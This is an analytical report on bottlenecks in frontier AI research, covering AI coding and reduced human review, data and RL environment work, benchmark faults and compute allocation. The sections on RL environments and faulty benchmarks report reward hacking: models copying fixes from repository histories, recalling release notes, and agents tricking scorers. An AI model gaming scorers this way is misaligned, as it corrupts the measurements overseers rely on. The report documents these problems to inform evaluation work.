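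Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues' preferred estimate of AI's contribution, which excludes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is a factor of 1.46. Adopting the AI tools brought an immediate gain of about 12%, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain. Their simplest estimate of the average gain from adoption was 42%, but two methods designed for staggered adoption gave only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. He and colleagues think these two methods understate a gain that grows over time.

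The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and fixes both rose, so the extra pull requests weren't just old work cut into smaller pieces.

Human review could not keep pace. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. People also reviewed less thoroughly, and the share of pull requests with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from 19% to 84%.

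The company therefore kept its speed by letting much of the code skip human review. AI-written code that did go to human reviewers took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging than comparable changes. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-written changes needed more follow-up fixes. They caution that these measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

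A frontier lab may gain more from AI than this company did, but missed errors could also do more harm there. The company's gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. Anthropic has existed only since 2021, so its code is closer in age to the newer group. When a feature breaks in a customer-support product, somebody will usually report it. A mistake in training code may only make the next model a little worse, and Wan and colleagues warn that some errors in new code don't appear in small tests at all. Low reversal rates would therefore be weaker reassurance at a lab, because engineers can only reverse mistakes they have noticed.

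Developers disagree about how much human review to keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM instructs its own agents that people must not review the code. A lab that did the same would no longer have to wait for reviewers, but the errors they used to catch would have to surface in experiments, where they would waste GPU time.

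### One model, many contributors

A change that wins its trial and passes review still has to go into the main model along with everyone else's changes. For pretraining, Reflection used what it calls a scaling ladder, a series of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, where the final model would have 23 billion. (Active parameters are the ones a model uses for any one token.) For the existing recipe, the team fitted a curve that shows how much compute it takes to reach a given error. It could then calculate the compute efficiency of any proposed change:

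CE = (compute the old recipe would need to reach the same error) / (compute the new recipe used)

If a proposal needs 100 units of compute to reach an error that the old recipe would need 110 units to reach, its CE is 1.10. Reflection accepted a proposal only if it improved efficiency reliably across the ladder without making training unstable or hurting later evaluations. It found that a change in CE had to exceed 5% to be distinguishable from noise. A 2% improvement could not be detected by itself, though ten such improvements would compound to about 22%.

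The team periodically bundled many proposals and trained the next model up the ladder with them. If the result matched the projection, the bundle became the new baseline. These runs also revealed changes that worked alone but interfered with one another. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 proposals form 190 pairs. If one bad proposal spoils a bundle of 20, engineers can find it in about five rounds by repeatedly testing half of the remaining proposals. If two proposals clash, the search takes longer because splitting them up hides the problem.

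Merging changes gets harder as a lab adds people. Suppose a lab needs two weeks to train and judge a bundle of changes, and each bundle builds on the last, so it can test 26 a year. Twice as many researchers, or agents, would propose twice as many changes, but the lab could still test only 26 bundles, each with more ways to go wrong. Extra chips can shorten each trial, but somebody still has to understand all the changes well enough to decide which ones to keep.

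Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 and writes Interconnects, says it seems impossible to expand the group that makes final decisions about a model's design and data. His account draws on off-the-record conversations with leaders at frontier labs, so outsiders can't check it in detail. He says the core teams at successful labs stay small even as the companies grow, and ideally fit in one room. He advises labs to add people only where the parts don't have to be designed together. For example, one team can work on post-training algorithms while another works on the model's character. But the engineers who build training tools shouldn't be separated from the researchers, because the tools have to suit a model that doesn't exist yet.

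Lambert has seen projects fail because managers tried to get every team member's contribution into the final model, or because too many people did work that distracted from the main goal. Releasing too many models for each gain in capability can also hold a lab back. Faster coding doesn't solve these problems of choosing and coordinating, and may make them worse by giving everyone more to contribute.

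Labs need fewer people when the recipe is already known. Lambert estimates that two to four engineers could apply an approach like Tülu 3's, while the original project had more than 20 authors and evaluated about 1,000 model versions, including some from competitors. He estimates that pushing the frontier costs ten times as much as repeating well-documented work. He also thinks labs can easily expand the teams that acquire data and create evaluations, because much of that work doesn't have to wait for decisions about the model.

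## Data, training environments and evaluations

Judging by people who do the work, Lambert is only half right that labs can easily expand their data teams. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain questioned 18 people at frontier labs, smaller new labs and startups that build RL environments. One founder said that finding experts isn't very hard but managing them and checking their work is, and called keeping up quality while scaling the number one bottleneck.

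Data work consists of filtering text for pretraining, paying people to write or grade examples, having models generate examples, and building RL environments. This section also covers evaluations because an evaluation has the same parts as an RL environment, and because a lab needs evaluations to tell whether new data helped.

### Filtering text for pretraining

Engineers collect web pages, papers and code and separate the text from the menus and advertising around it. Programs then remove duplicates and pages that a filter rates as poor. Finally, the team decides how much of each source to keep, as the Olmo team did when it chose its pretraining mix. Most of the work is computation that runs unattended. People spend their time reading samples, designing filters and interpreting trial runs.

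Labs also have to keep test questions out of the training text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering by canary strings, which are unique strings that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from the training text.

Getting permission to use code and products is harder to automate. The most useful code is often in private repositories, where companies keep their software and its history. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that data vendors spend huge amounts on buying these repositories. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say they believe buyers are acquiring defunct startups just for their code. Owners of popular services are also restricting access. Google, for example, has cut the rate at which outsiders can scrape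 products such as Gmail.

A lab can train on new text without waiting for its next base model. In mid-training, it continues pretraining an existing model on selected material, such as recent news or records of earlier RL attempts. Kourabi and Patel report that Meta used a trillion tokens this way for a recent model, and they expect OpenAI uses five to ten times as many. They also say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so the data that improved those models must have been added without training a new one.

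### Paying people for examples

Contractors design tasks, write reference answers with explanations, specify how to score attempts, and sometimes do the grading themselves. Lawyers do this for legal tasks and doctors for medical ones. According to Kourabi and Patel, labs usually find contractors through firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake, and a contract typically commits a lab to a field for at least a quarter.

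The slow part is making sure that contractors' answers are useful. A researcher at one of the newer labs told Barber and Denain that it is hard to find people to oversee the work. The overseers have to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't pasting in a language model's answers.

Changing suppliers can also interrupt the work. Scale AI, once one of the largest data contractors, had revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of it, several other labs largely stopped using it, because Meta could have learned from their orders which data they wanted most. OpenAI is now building its own team, which will also let it avoid paying the vendors' profit margins.

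### Having models write the data

To make synthetic data, a lab has a model generate many examples from some starting material, discards the bad ones and trains on the rest. Examples can also come from other work. When a model solves an RL task, the lab can keep the successful attempt and train the next model on it.

Training on worked examples requires only one good attempt at a task, whereas RL needs several attempts with different scores. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore found worked examples more practical where good answers are easy to produce but hard to grade reliably. One founder added that labs behind the frontier prefer worked examples because large-scale RL is difficult to set up.

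The cost of synthetic data is mostly inference and can be low. ChinaTalk describes labs that ask a stronger model for good slide decks and train their own models on the results. This method, called distillation, is much cheaper than building an environment. But a lab at the frontier has no stronger outside model to learn from, so it needs another way to ensure the quality of its synthetic data.

A lab can check code by running it. SWE-smith, a public project that Kourabi and Patel describe, has a model install existing software and then creates bugs in it, for example by asking a model to add a subtle error or by removing a loop. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one of the software's own tests fail.

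In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, and his former student Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning from experience. Their objection is weaker against training tasks built on bugs in real programs than against tasks with simulated customers, whose reactions come from the same kind of model as the one being trained.

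### Building an RL environment

An environment for office work might be a copy of Excel or a travel website, with hundreds of tasks. In coding, each task often has its own environment, because setting up a program in a particular state takes little work. Some environments are whole fictional businesses. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation* describes a pillow manufacturer that exists only as financial records, emails, performance reviews and office gossip.

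Kourabi and Patel use SWE-rebench, a public collection, to show how coding tasks are made, and expect labs to use similar methods. The collection began with 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 open repositories whose licences allow reuse. Changes were kept only if engineers had merged them, they fixed a clearly described problem, and they came with tests. A language model then read each repository's files and wrote instructions for installing the software, and a program ran the tests with and without the engineers' fix. A task was valid if at least one test failed without the fix, all the failing tests passed with it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original changes.

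Other fields rarely have such records, so someone has to build the environment from scratch. The figures below, except the compute estimate, come from Barber and Denain and from Kourabi and Patel.

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its scorer | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
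| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 |
| Contract with a vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

The compute figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in the answer. It assumes that an attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, that the model makes 64 attempts in a run, and that the lab uses the task in five runs:

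500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400

On these numbers, saving $1,000 on a task makes little sense if a bad task wastes $2,400 of compute. But compute costs a lab less than it charges customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If $15 is a customer's price, that ratio would cut the $2,400 to about $360. Whether expensive tasks are worth buying then depends on whether the lab could have sold that compute or used it for something better.

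Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. RL learns from differences between attempts, so the model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, a model has a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts and a 73% chance in 64. Once the pass rate reaches about 70%, a lab might replace the task with a harder one.

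The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A coding model might look up the solution online or find the fix in the repository's later history. Preventing this takes many rounds of trying the task, reading the attempts and changing the scorer. Another problem is software that looks right but doesn't work properly. One lab researcher complained that many environments are useless, buggy copies of websites that were generated hastily.

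Environments that involve the physical world are slower still. According to Kourabi and Patel, a biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and many take days. Faster programming does not shorten the time cells take to grow.

### Scoring every checkpoint

Outsiders see a few evaluation scores when a company releases a model. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a discussion among Mechanize staff, Niederman, Yang and Erdil explain that a lab may have hundreds of unreleased checkpoints for each model it releases. The lab has to score these checkpoints because people change the training every day, and a change that seems to work may be making the model worse.

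Neighbouring checkpoints differ so little that a lab has to run each evaluation task many times to tell them apart. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks and the model has a 50% chance of passing each. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 7.1 percentage points. With 30 attempts per task, it falls to 1.3. Scoring 200 checkpoints this way takes 6,000 attempts per task, compared with 320 for the RL task in Mechanize's estimate. Niederman and colleagues conclude that labs should pay much more for an evaluation task than for an RL task, because they run it so many more times.

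Repeating an evaluation reduces noise, but it can't fix a scorer that measures the wrong thing, and it doesn't help when the only reliable scorer is a person. In GDPval, an OpenAI evaluation of office work, experts choose between a model's work and a human professional's on tasks that take people several hours. OpenAI calls this scoring resource-intensive. A lab can't assemble such a panel for every daily checkpoint, and for a project that takes months, the experts might need days to judge a single attempt. Labs are therefore likely to guide development with tasks that a program can score.

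That choice can mislead them about ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Two faulty benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified shows how long faults can remain in a test that almost everyone uses. It gives a model a description of a problem in real software and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. The faults remained even though OpenAI had the problems checked carefully when it created the set in 2024. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, about 5,100 reviews in all, and 500 passed.

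In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown came from the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too strict. One problem required support for a Python feature, and its tests failed any correct solution that didn't name a function "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements missing from the description. For example, one original fix resolved three separate issues, and the benchmark described only one of them but tested all three.

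A model that solved every other problem and failed those 82 would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could reach through programming skill alone. Some progress beyond that came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its reasoning showed that it knew a detail from the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. When a lab compares two training recipes, such a test can favour the one with more of the answers in its training data over the one that produces a better programmer.

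OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder set with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also adopted it, saying in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would give a clearer signal. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

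If correct solutions failed all the broken tasks, a model that didn't cheat could score at most about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of them. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them don't cancel out, because they affect models differently.

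Both benchmarks took their tasks from the history of public software projects, as SWE-rebench does for training tasks. Programmers write tests to check their own fix, so a test may require a specific function name. In an RL environment, such a test would lower the scores of correct solutions that use another name, and training would push the model away from them.

### Environments for a new field, step by step

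The startup Halluminate builds environments for work such as due diligence, the checking that a buyer does before acquiring a company. The business magazine Inc. Russia describes Halluminate's test, for which people who work on such deals wrote and checked 88 tasks based on real transactions. One task gave the model 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting minutes and asked it to revise a contract. The terms had changed along the way, so the model had to find the latest instructions and leave everything else alone. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% across the test.

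The invented schedule below is for 20 practitioners working on 200 tasks of this kind, with each step starting after the previous one ends.

| Step | Who does it now | Weeks | Can models take it over? | Weeks with model help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find work that current models do badly | A researcher and a practitioner | 1 | Partly. Agents can run the trials, but the practitioner has to spot the mistakes | 1 |
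| Recruit and brief practitioners | A vendor's managers | 2 | Partly. Software can screen applicants | 2 |
| Create the files and software | Engineers | 3 | Mostly, if a person compares the result with the real thing | 0.5 |
| Write tasks and rubrics | Practitioners | 3 | Models can write drafts, but practitioners decide what counts as right | 1 |
| Solve each task without seeing the answer | Other practitioners | 2 | Only for tasks that models can already do | 2 |
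| Run the model, read its attempts and repair the scorers | Engineers and practitioners | 2 | Partly. Agents can flag suspicious attempts | 2 |
| Total | | 13 | | 8.5 |

Models do most of the building and drafting, but the project goes only 1.5 times as fast because nearly all the remaining time involves practitioners. Each task takes a day to solve, so 200 tasks occupy 20 people for two weeks. Hiring 40 people would halve that time, but the lab would have twice as many people to manage.

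Tasks this long would probably cost more than the usual $2,000. At $5,000 each, plus $300,000 for the software, the set would cost $1.3 million. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so a large lab could pay for hundreds of such projects, but it might not find enough people to supervise them.

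A second set of environments for the same field would be quicker to build, because the practitioners and software are already in place, but the lab will need one fairly soon. Jerry Wu, chief executive of Halluminate, says that the difficulty of environments has to double roughly every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. Wu sells environments, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but rising benchmark scores suggest he is right that the difficulty has to increase.

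### Models as builders and checkers

Models already do much of the work of building training environments. They write the installation instructions for SWE-rebench tasks and the bugs for SWE-smith, and some companies have them write scoring rubrics. Kourabi and Patel see a lot of promise in model-written rubrics but say that labs still concentrate on data from people. ChinaTalk expects purchased environments to lose value as models improve, since a lab could eventually ask a model like GPT-6 Astra to make a slide-design environment instead of buying one.

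OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro is a rare direct comparison of models and people at finding broken tasks. An automated filter reviewed the tasks, the tests and earlier attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents that could run the software then examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and identified 249 as broken.

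The filter saved the engineers from reading the other 445 tasks, a large improvement over the 2024 review. But nobody reports how many faults remain in those 445, so the true rate could be higher than 30%. The agents were also worst at catching weak tests, which are the most important fault to catch in a training environment because a model can pass them without finishing the job and be rewarded for it. The engineers judged that weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%.

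Niederman and colleagues describe the same weakness in models that test their own work. One of their evaluations gives a model 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, an old Nintendo console. The model can compare its program with a perfect one at any time. Most models only check that a game starts, and the better ones press a few buttons to get past the menu. None of them plays the games, so the programs usually start well and then go wrong during play.

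A model that overlooks a difficult case when it writes a program will probably also overlook it when it writes the scorer, so training against that scorer won't teach the model to handle the case. People, or records of how real users behave, have to supply the cases the model misses. But people miss things too, as Anthropic's researchers did when their agents kept finding new ways to trick the scorer.

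### Does each new field need its own data?

Lifland and Newman disagree about whether to count data work separately, partly because they disagree about how well a model's skills transfer to new fields. Lifland expects a system that can manage long coding projects to have general skills that transfer to other work, and he expects very capable systems to learn a new field from little data. He also doubts that code is much easier to train on than other work once projects take months, because a half-finished program is as hard to score as a half-finished business plan. Newman expects each field to need its own data and experts.

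The market for environments supports Newman's view. Labs buy environments separately for each field, and one founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but don't improve other skills as much. Robotics is an extreme case. Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* reports that the largest open collection of robots performing tasks contains only 3,500 hours. A startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film its cleaners.

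Other evidence suggests that skills do transfer. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that scores on benchmarks in very different fields tend to rise together. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch hasn't named and that developers probably didn't train them on. They can also write large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But scores could also rise together because labs buy data for every field at once, and Epoch considers it unclear how well RL carries over to tasks that are hard to check. Improvement in a field where no lab had bought data would be better evidence of transfer.

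Barber and Denain describe creating tasks and environments as a key bottleneck, though many of the people they interviewed sell them. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, a small share of its compute bill. That could mean that data isn't holding the lab back, or that vendors can't supply more at the quality it wants. One founder said that only the difficulty of making enough good tasks kept their company's revenue from growing faster.

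Most of these fields matter less for the pace of AI research. A shortage of lawyers to write tasks delays a model that is good at law, but the lab can still use its current model to write code and run experiments. Labs already employ machine learning experts, which Barber and Denain give as one reason for them to build some environments in-house. Scoring is the harder problem. To train agents out of the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found, a lab needs a scorer that can tell a sound research decision from a poor one. Its own researchers may not know whether a decision was sound until months later.

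## How computing power is divided between experiments, final runs and customers

Labs use chips to filter text, test recipes, score checkpoints, do final training runs and answer customers. A lab has a fixed number of chips at any moment, so the ones answering customers can't be used for experiments. The pace of research depends on how many chips are left for experiments, but labs rarely publish that number. Some figures have come out since January 2026 because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their spending.

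### What final runs cost

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which $5 billion went to R&D and $2 billion to inference, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of an Epoch AI estimate. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models, such as GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million. They calculate that this was 9.6% of R&D compute spending, which is about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending.

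The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Some of it paid for failures. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Denain and Wu wanted to know whether OpenAI was unusual. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and disclosed a year of R&D compute spending, $141 million and $216 million respectively. Neither disclosed the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu estimated it from the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that each published model took to train:

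cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second, about 989 trillion for the Nvidia chips they assumed. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that training achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For pretraining they assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

A run of 10^24 operations at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 each. The same run costs $1.2 million with the most favourable utilisation and price in their ranges, and $5.6 million with the least favourable. To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. In each repeat they used one utilisation and one price for all the models, since both depend mostly on market conditions at the time. An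 error in either therefore shifts the estimates for every model in the same direction and doesn't average out.

Final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These figures match each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, because a company pays for compute months before the release.

MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the company's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%, but this is too low because the R&D total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is more likely too high. Its reported spending covers rented compute but not the hardware it owns, so its real R&D total was larger.

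The method also counts the computing power used to train any unreleased model as research, so a lab that reserves its best model for its own staff for six months will seem to use less on final runs than it does.

### Dollars and operations

Final runs can account for a larger share of a lab's computing than of its spending, because their chips are busy nearly all the time, whereas chips used for experiments often sit idle between runs or while someone debugs a failed job. Suppose final runs take 10% of R&D spending and reach 30% utilisation, while everything else reaches 10%. The final runs then do 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 units of computing and the rest does 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09, so final runs account for a quarter of all operations.

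A final run with a lot of RL, by contrast, costs more per operation, because RL involves a great deal of inference, which uses a chip's arithmetic less fully than ordinary training does. Denain and Wu give two ranges for RL utilisation, 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. The difference matters more as labs do more RL.

Spending is still the more useful measure for estimating a lab's pace, because a chip that one team has reserved is unavailable to other teams even when it is idle.

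A final run can use a small share of a lab's yearly compute and still occupy most of its chips while it lasts. The low share for final runs is therefore compatible with Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, in which most of a lab's chips work on one big training run. If a lab uses 10% of its yearly R&D compute on a single run of 45 days, about an eighth of the year, that run takes 81% of the R&D chips during those weeks. Teams running experiments have to wait or make do with the remaining 19%. Over the whole year, though, cancelling the run would give experiments only a ninth more compute.

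A lab that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what works. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, fits this expectation. Z.ai doesn't, since its research share is close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies, with wide error bars, can't settle the matter, but even the two followers spent far more on research than on final runs. Copying also takes time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with them.

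### Research and customers at Anthropic

Newer figures for a frontier lab come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before offering shares to the public. Tom's Hardware used the filing and some estimates to break down Anthropic's compute spending. The customer figures below are upper limits and the research figures are lower limits.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
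|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Paying customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free use of Claude | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

In a year, Anthropic's spending on research grew almost fivefold and its spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold, although revenue grew 14-fold. The research figure also includes spending on the agents that its staff use for ordinary work. It doesn't separate out final runs, so nobody can use it to update the 9.6% that Denain and Wu found for OpenAI.

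Anthropic's research share of at least 66% is close to OpenAI's 71% in 2024, but the two aren't strictly comparable. Customers can buy both companies' models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose data centers then run the inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales as its own and pays for the computing, while OpenAI accounts for them differently. The documentation adds that a lab may not control the chips in those data centers and may be unable to move them to research. Part of the 27% may therefore never have been available for experiments.

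Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch estimates that this spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

Anthropic's spending on compute rose 77% in the third quarter, from $5.6 billion in the second, but $5 billion of the third-quarter total went on capacity rented under short-term commitments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts, so the rise in spending overstates the growth in chips. Revenue rose 47% over the same period, so Anthropic earned about $1.71 in revenue per dollar spent on compute, down from $2.08.

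Anthropic treats its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides them. If research kept its 66% share in the third quarter, it received about $6.5 billion, more than in the first half of the year. But that share may have fallen, because the quarter's extra spending could equally have gone to customers Anthropic had been unable to serve.

### How a lab gets more chips

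Labs' contracts for compute include delivery dates, which give a rough idea of how long it takes to add more. The examples below come from OpenAI's account of its research and from press reports of Anthropic's filings.

| Way to get compute | Example | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Move chips from one use to another | OpenAI, after restricting work on Astra in August 2026 | Within a week |
| Rent for a short term | Anthropic, $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Short, at a higher price |
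| Rent a data center that already exists | Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI, signed from May to October 2026 | Full capacity due in December 2026 |
| Sign a multi-year contract | Anthropic's usual purchases | 12 to 18 months |
| Reserve chips for later years | Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, for Anthropic | 2028 to 2031 |

The quick ways for a lab to gain compute, such as taking over another company's data center, only reallocate existing chips. This can continue for some time because most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to an Epoch AI estimate. For a lab's total to keep growing threefold or fourfold a year, however, companies have to make, house and power more chips.

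Only a few companies supply the chips. Most of the world's capacity for making the most advanced ones is in Taiwan, mainly at TSMC, and Anthropic warns investors that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are at an early stage. The chips also need fast memory, which now accounts for 63% of the cost of their components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Supply is nevertheless growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped computing power equivalent to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount it shipped in the second. That is more than Epoch's estimate of roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents for all of OpenAI, although Broadcom's chips go to several buyers.

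Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, far more than most companies can pay. Amazon has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to five gigawatts of capacity, which would cost about $190 billion at that rate. Converge Digest reports a target of nearly one gigawatt by the end of 2026.

Electricity is the part of its computing supply that a lab controls least. A new data center may need a grid connection, network upgrades and new power stations, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity in the United States, told all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to defend or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of the grid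 upgrades its data centers need, but paying doesn't speed up permits. Its prospectus lists permits, legal challenges and supply-chain disruptions among the things that could delay power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

On-site generators can shorten the wait. The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators, though Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

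These steps can overlap, so a site opens when the longest one is finished. For example, if a lab ordered chips that take 12 months, began a building that takes 18 and requested a grid connection that takes 30, all on the same day, the site would open after 30 months. Getting the chips in six months would not open it any sooner. Generators that supplied power after 15 months would let it open after 18, when the building is finished, and faster construction would then save time.

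Software can be changed much faster. An engineer with an agent can rewrite a training program in a day, and the lab can use the result the same week, but this doesn't bring the grid connection forward. AI systems could begin to help with factories and construction, but annual AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion, and Epoch AI argues that a sharp acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Better algorithms could get more out of existing chips in the meantime, though how far research can make up for scarce chips is a separate question.

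Money has so far limited computing power less than construction has. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It expected to raise another $84.6 billion by selling shares. It owes $70.7 billion under purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027.

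The $70.7 billion helps forecast Anthropic's compute spending, because substantially all of its commitments are for compute and infrastructure. Its third-quarter spending was equivalent to about $40 billion a year, so the contracts it has already signed imply that its compute spending will rise by at least three-quarters, before any short-notice rentals. Outsiders can therefore predict roughly how much compute a lab will have a year ahead to test its ideas, even though they can't predict the ideas themselves.

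### Agents as a new user of compute

Research staff used to need compute mainly for training runs and experiments. Now they also use AI agents, which run all day on the same kinds of chips. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the per-token rates that outside developers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

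Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. Over 250 working days, the agents cost $150,000 at $600 a day, a little over two-fifths of that salary. At $7,000 a day, they cost $1.75 million, or five salaries.

The growth is recent. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, read OpenAI's chart as showing median spending of about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 in late August. On average, spending doubled about every six weeks, but it barely changed from June into July and then quadrupled. Willison's best guess is that it quadrupled because staff had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

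Epoch AI fitted a growth curve whose rate could change partway through, and found that spending had recently doubled about every month. The fit covers a short period. If Willison is right, part of the growth in that period came from a one-off jump to a better model, and spending may rise in steps when new models appear.

API prices overstate what the agents cost OpenAI to run. If OpenAI spends 15 cents to serve a dollar's worth of tokens, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, the median researcher's $600 of daily usage costs it about $90. At $2 per GPU-hour, that pays for 45 GPU-hours a day, or about two GPUs running around the clock. One RL trial on an 8-billion-parameter model takes 800 GPU-hours, about as much computing power as the median researcher's agents use in 18 days.

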